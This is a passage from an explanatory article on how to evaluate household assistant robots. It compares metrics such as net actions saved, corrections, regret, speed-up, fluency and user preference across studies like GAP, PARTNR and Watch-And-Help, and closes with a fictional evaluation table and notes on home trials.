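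$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 25}{2 \times 25 + (7 + 10) + 65} \approx 0.38$$

The net saving leaves out the extra effort of the 10 corrections. If each correction takes the user $k$ more actions than the original move would have, the robot saves $18 - 10k$ actions, which falls to zero at $k = 1.8$. Carrying a bowl from the counter instead of the cupboard takes almost no extra effort, but a search through the kitchen could easily take more than 1.8 extra actions. Patel and Chernova therefore report the net saving and the corrections separately.

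F1 can also rank robots in the wrong order. A second robot might let the user skip 30 actions, cause 17 undos and need no corrections. Its F1 would be higher, at 0.41, but its net saving would be only 13 actions. The first robot is better whenever a correction takes less than half the effort of an extra action.

### GAP

Patel and Chernova also built their own unprompted robot, called GAP, for grounding, anticipation and planning. It works from a log of object movements:

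1. A language model divides each day's log into stretches of activity and names the goal behind each one. It revises the names as it sees more, so "cereal for breakfast" might become "cereal or oatmeal breakfast".
2. For each goal, GAP builds a *task graph*. Each point in the graph is the movement of an object to a place, and each link has a probability that one movement follows another.
3. During the day, a particle filter keeps 1,000 guesses about what the user is doing. Each guess can include up to three unfinished goals, and a new action can continue one of them, start another or belong to none.
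4. A neural network predicts which goal will come next and when it will start.
5. A planner proposes movements that would help with the current or coming goal. It favours those whose preparatory steps are complete, whose time has nearly come, and which this user has tended to accept. After a rejection, it holds back from repeating the movement that day.

The third step would help with the parent who alternates between making soup and packing tomorrow's lunch, because GAP can treat both as unfinished instead of repeatedly switching its inferred goal from one to the other. The designer also doesn't have to give GAP a list of goals. For the first five days GAP only observes, and it retrains every five days on everything it has observed, including its own actions.

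The table gives results as percentages of the actions the user would have taken alone. "Language model alone" is GPT-4o mini, given up to two weeks of logs and prompted to predict what the user will need.

| Robot | Net saved, reacting user | Corrected, reacting user | Net saved, scripted user | Corrected, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
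| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With the reacting user, STREAK and the language model alone added far more work than they saved. For every 100 actions the user would have taken alone, STREAK caused about 160 extra ones, even though Patel and Chernova had limited it to two actions per time step to keep it from running out of control. GAP saved a net 17.7%, but that benefit would disappear if each correction took about 1.5 extra actions. SLaTe-PRO's benefit would disappear at about 0.1 extra actions per correction.

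About a quarter of GAP's actions with the reacting user prepared for a goal that hadn't started yet, such as getting the pan out before anyone had started cooking. These actions had a precision of 0.53, compared with 0.62 for help with the current goal.

The other methods' results depend heavily on which simulated user they served. With the scripted user, SLaTe-PRO saved less than STREAK and the language model alone, but with the reacting user it saved more than either. The scripted user never puts anything back, so a robot can scatter objects around the house without penalty until somebody needs them. GAP came first among the real methods with both users, which is better evidence than either result alone.

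However, the experiment used only three simulated households, with a small language model simulating the people. The researchers told the model to move objects in the way that minimised its own effort, so the simulation left out preferences such as disliking noise or enjoying doing something oneself. The simulated user could bring a planned goal forward but couldn't adopt a new one, such as switching to an omelette. The value part of the definition, $\Delta V$, was therefore close to zero throughout, and the experiment measured only effort. It also counted every action as the same effort, whether the user was carrying a spoon or a full pot. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check whether the language model is a good substitute.

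### Regret against a fully informed robot

The comparison with no robot shows whether the robot was worth having. *Regret* measures how much better it could have been. It is the difference between what a robot that knew the person's goal or weights would have achieved, $J^*$, and what the actual robot achieved, $J$:

$$\text{Regret} = J^* - J$$

In the dinner example, the expected value is 6.0 for a robot at even odds and 8.4 for the informed robot. The difference, 2.4, is the first robot's expected regret and also the value of a truthful answer from the parent.

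In Patel and Chernova's test, GAP was 26.7 percentage points behind the oracle with the reacting user and 20.5 behind with the scripted one. Regret alone doesn't show whether a robot was useful. GAP probably was, despite its high regret, and a robot with low regret can be useless if the task gave it little chance to help.

Regret also depends on what the informed robot can do with its information. The oracle in that test had to wait until one step before each movement, and an informed robot with a better planner might have saved more. The larger problem is that nobody knows real people's true weights, so a researcher can calculate regret only in a simulation or in a game that assigns the weights.

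### Speed-up

Household simulations often measure *speed-up*, which compares the number of steps the person takes alone with the number the team takes together:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}} - 1$$

A speed-up of 0 means the helper made no difference, and 1 means the team took half as long.

*Watch-And-Help* (2020) tests a helper that watches one demonstration of a household task and then helps with the same task in a different flat. On tasks that mixed two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, the best of the main methods had a speed-up of 0.21, or about 17% fewer steps. But the share of tasks finished within the time limit fell from 95.4% when the simulated person worked alone to 88.6% with the helper. The test's combined score gives 1 point for finishing and subtracts 0.004 per step, so this drop lowered the score by the same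 amount as 17 extra steps per task.

A speed-up doesn't always mean the robot understood the goal. A helper that acted at random sometimes sped things up by opening cupboards, which let the simulated person see inside. A capable helper with the wrong goal did more harm, often undoing the person's work. Its goal conflicted with the person's in 40% of episodes.

Averaging the ratios can also mislead. Suppose a person working alone takes 100 steps on each of two tasks. With the robot, one takes 20 steps and the other takes 200. The speed-ups are 4 and −0.5, which average 1.75, even though the total has risen from 200 steps to 220.

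*NOPA* uses the same measure in a version of the test where the helper infers the goal as the task proceeds, and *MindZero* still used that version in 2026. Speed-up is hardly affected when a helper leaves objects in the wrong place. The NOPA helper returns objects it has picked up by mistake, and when the researchers removed this ability, speed-up fell only slightly, but the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes around the home.

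A plan can also save the team time but give the person more work. If a parent and a robot take turns and each take 10 steps, the plan has 20 steps. A plan of 18 steps in which the parent takes 14 is faster but harder on the parent. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* therefore reports the human's work separately from the length of the joint plan when evaluating CLIPS.

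### When help takes longer

A robot sometimes slows down a task even though it takes over part of the work. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) found this in a large test of household tasks in 60 simulated houses. The study recruited 129 non-experts, who controlled a figure on a screen. Some worked alone, some with a second person who controlled the robot, and some with a robot controlled by a language model.

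| Team | Tasks completed | Steps | Subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large language model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small trained model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

The small model had learned from the large one's successful attempts and was 8.6 times faster at producing answers, which may explain why people finished sooner with it. Even so, they took 13% more steps than people working alone, which shows that different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same robot. Both models were versions of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

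By speed-up, the small model did harm, with a score of −0.12. By share of work, it helped, because it took over 26% of the subtasks. If a parent treats a 1% change in time and a 1% change in the number of subtasks as equally large, and puts a weight $w$ on time and $1-w$ on work, the robot is worth having when

$$26(1-w) > 13w$$

This holds for any $w$ below two thirds. For the large model, the limit is about 0.29. The calculation treats the person's share of subtasks as their effort, which favors the robot because it ignores the effort of monitoring it.

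The robot's share of the work can also overstate how much it helped. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) reports a similar ratio, and in its ordinary indoor tasks, a helper that acted at random still did 9% of the completed work, compared with 22% for one controlled by GPT-4. *Smart Help* (2024) counts help as necessary only when a goal is beyond the person's abilities, and measures how often the robot helps in those cases. This would suit the old man better than a count of subtasks, since he wants help with the heavy pot but not with the seasoning.

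The PARTNR results also suggest that simulated users can be poor substitutes for real people. When a language model also played the person, the large model's robot did about 60% of the subtasks, compared with 16% when it worked with real people, but the pair completed only 73% of tasks. Real people recovered from the robot's mistakes much better and left it less to do. In *Watch-And-Help*, real people also coped better than the simulated person with a helper that had a random goal. They saw that it might be working against them and finished other parts of the task first, while the simulated person kept competing with it over the same objects.

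### Fluency and idle time

Two teams can finish in the same time although one works smoothly and the other keeps stopping. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, defines fluency as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronized team, and sets out ways to measure it both from people's ratings and from timings. *MAD-TN* (2019) lists his four timing measures:

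- human idle time, when the person isn't doing anything
- robot idle time, when the robot isn't
- concurrent activity, when both are working
- functional delay, the gap between one partner finishing and the other starting

*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) measures functional delay in a packing task as the time between the person withdrawing their hand and the robot starting to reach. It cites Hoffman's finding that idle times and functional delay correlate strongly with how fluent people think the team is, but notes that researchers haven't agreed on the best measures. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* varied the timing of human and robot actions in an online video experiment and found no differences on most rating scales. People may judge timing differently when they are waiting for the robot themselves.

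Idle time also means something different at home. A factory worker waiting for a robot to bring a part is losing time, but a parent who sits down for ten minutes while the robot washes up may value that rest more than anything else the robot did that day. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record whether the person was waiting for the robot, as well as how long they were idle.

### Measuring performance and preference together

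Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured both how well a team did and which robot people preferred. They analysed data from 196 online participants, who each moved a figure around a screen, working with a virtual robot to complete five or six small tasks as fast as possible. Either partner could do some tasks alone, but others needed both partners at once.

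Each participant worked with three robots. The *fixed* robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. The *reactive* robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the *predictive* robot replanned while the person was still moving. For half the participants, the predictive robot knew at once where the person was going. For the other half, it inferred the destination from the person's movement, using Bayes' rule and a model of human choice as noisily rational, and was wrong about 27% of the time.

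| Robot | Time saved per round, compared with reactive | Rating on a 7-point scale, compared with reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −0.52 seconds | −0.72 |
| Predictive, inferring the goal | 0.47 seconds | +0.91 |
| Predictive, told the goal | 0.69 seconds | +1.44 |

People clearly noticed differences of half a second, and their preference for the predictive robot grew over the session. They still preferred it after many wrong guesses, probably because it corrected its mistakes as soon as the person's direction became clear.

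The robot that inferred goals completed more of the one-person tasks than the robot that was told the goals, but its team was slower. Liu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes mistook the person's goal and worked on a different task. Judging the robots by their share of the work would again favor the one that helped less.

The survey had separate questions about fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness, but the differences between robots were similar on all five. Participants may have been reporting one overall impression, so good ratings on all five aren't necessarily independent evidence.

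Performance and preference were also likely to agree here, because the participants had one objective, speed, and Liu and colleagues paid them a bonus for it. People in the joystick studies cared about more than speed, and the faster method sometimes left them feeling less in control. A preference rating can reflect objectives that the researchers forgot to measure, but it doesn't show which objective affected the rating.

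### Reporting each objective separately

Plan A, the noisy dinner, would do well on most of these measures, including the count of undone actions. Other common measures, such as the rank correlation between inferred and true weights, the number of questions the robot asks and people's trust in it, may help explain why a robot did well or badly, but none of them measures whether the child stayed asleep.

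A better report would give a separate result for each objective, beside the person's effort and the occasions when the person and the robot overrode each other. It would also include the two comparisons, with no robot and with a fully informed one. Here is a fictional report on 30 evenings in each condition:

| | No robot | Robot | Fully informed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes until dinner | 60 | 40 | 35 |
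| Evenings when the child woke | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Parent's actions per evening | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Minutes per evening spent answering or supervising | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Robot actions per evening that the parent undid or corrected | – | 9 | 1 |
| Orders the robot overrode, in total | – | 1 | 0 |

The speed-up, calculated from the average times, is 0.5, and the parent takes 30% fewer actions. Both figures favor the robot, but neither includes how often it woke the child. The full table shows that the robot saved 600 minutes over the month and woke the child three more times, or 200 minutes saved per extra waking. Some parents would accept that trade and others would not. The last column shows that the trade was unnecessary, because a robot that understood the parent would have been faster without waking the child any more often than usual.

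The second row counts bad evenings instead of averaging the noise because an average could hide them, as the average of plans A and B hid that every other evening was loud. The number of undone actions also needs interpretation, since a low number may mean that the robot was right, that its mistakes were irreversible or that the parent had given up correcting it.

When several people live in the house, the report needs separate rows for each person's effort and objectives. A robot could spare the parent 30 actions by leaving 20 of them to the older child, and a combined total would show only that the household did 10 fewer.

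### What a test at home would need

None of these experiments, including Patel and Chernova's in 2026, put a robot in a family's home. They used simulations, games and videos, except for the packing task, which was unrelated to housework. Patel and Chernova explain that testing such robots with real people is costly and risky, especially because it takes a long time.

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same evening with and without the robot. A real evening can't be repeated, so the nearest equivalent in a family's home is to switch the robot on for some randomly chosen weeks and off for others, then compare them. This comparison is still imperfect, because a family that has got used to the robot may cook more ambitious meals when it is on and order a takeaway when it is off. Part of that change is the extra value that the recorded tests leave out, so the researchers would have to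 record what the family chose to do as well as how long it took.

Such a study takes a long time when the events it measures are rare. In the fictional report, the child woke on 2 of 30 evenings without the robot and 5 of 30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If those were the true rates, a study would need roughly 160 evenings with the robot and 160 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One family would need most of a year to complete them. Twenty families could finish in a little over two weeks, but that is too short to show how they adapt to the robot or whether they still want it after the novelty wears off.
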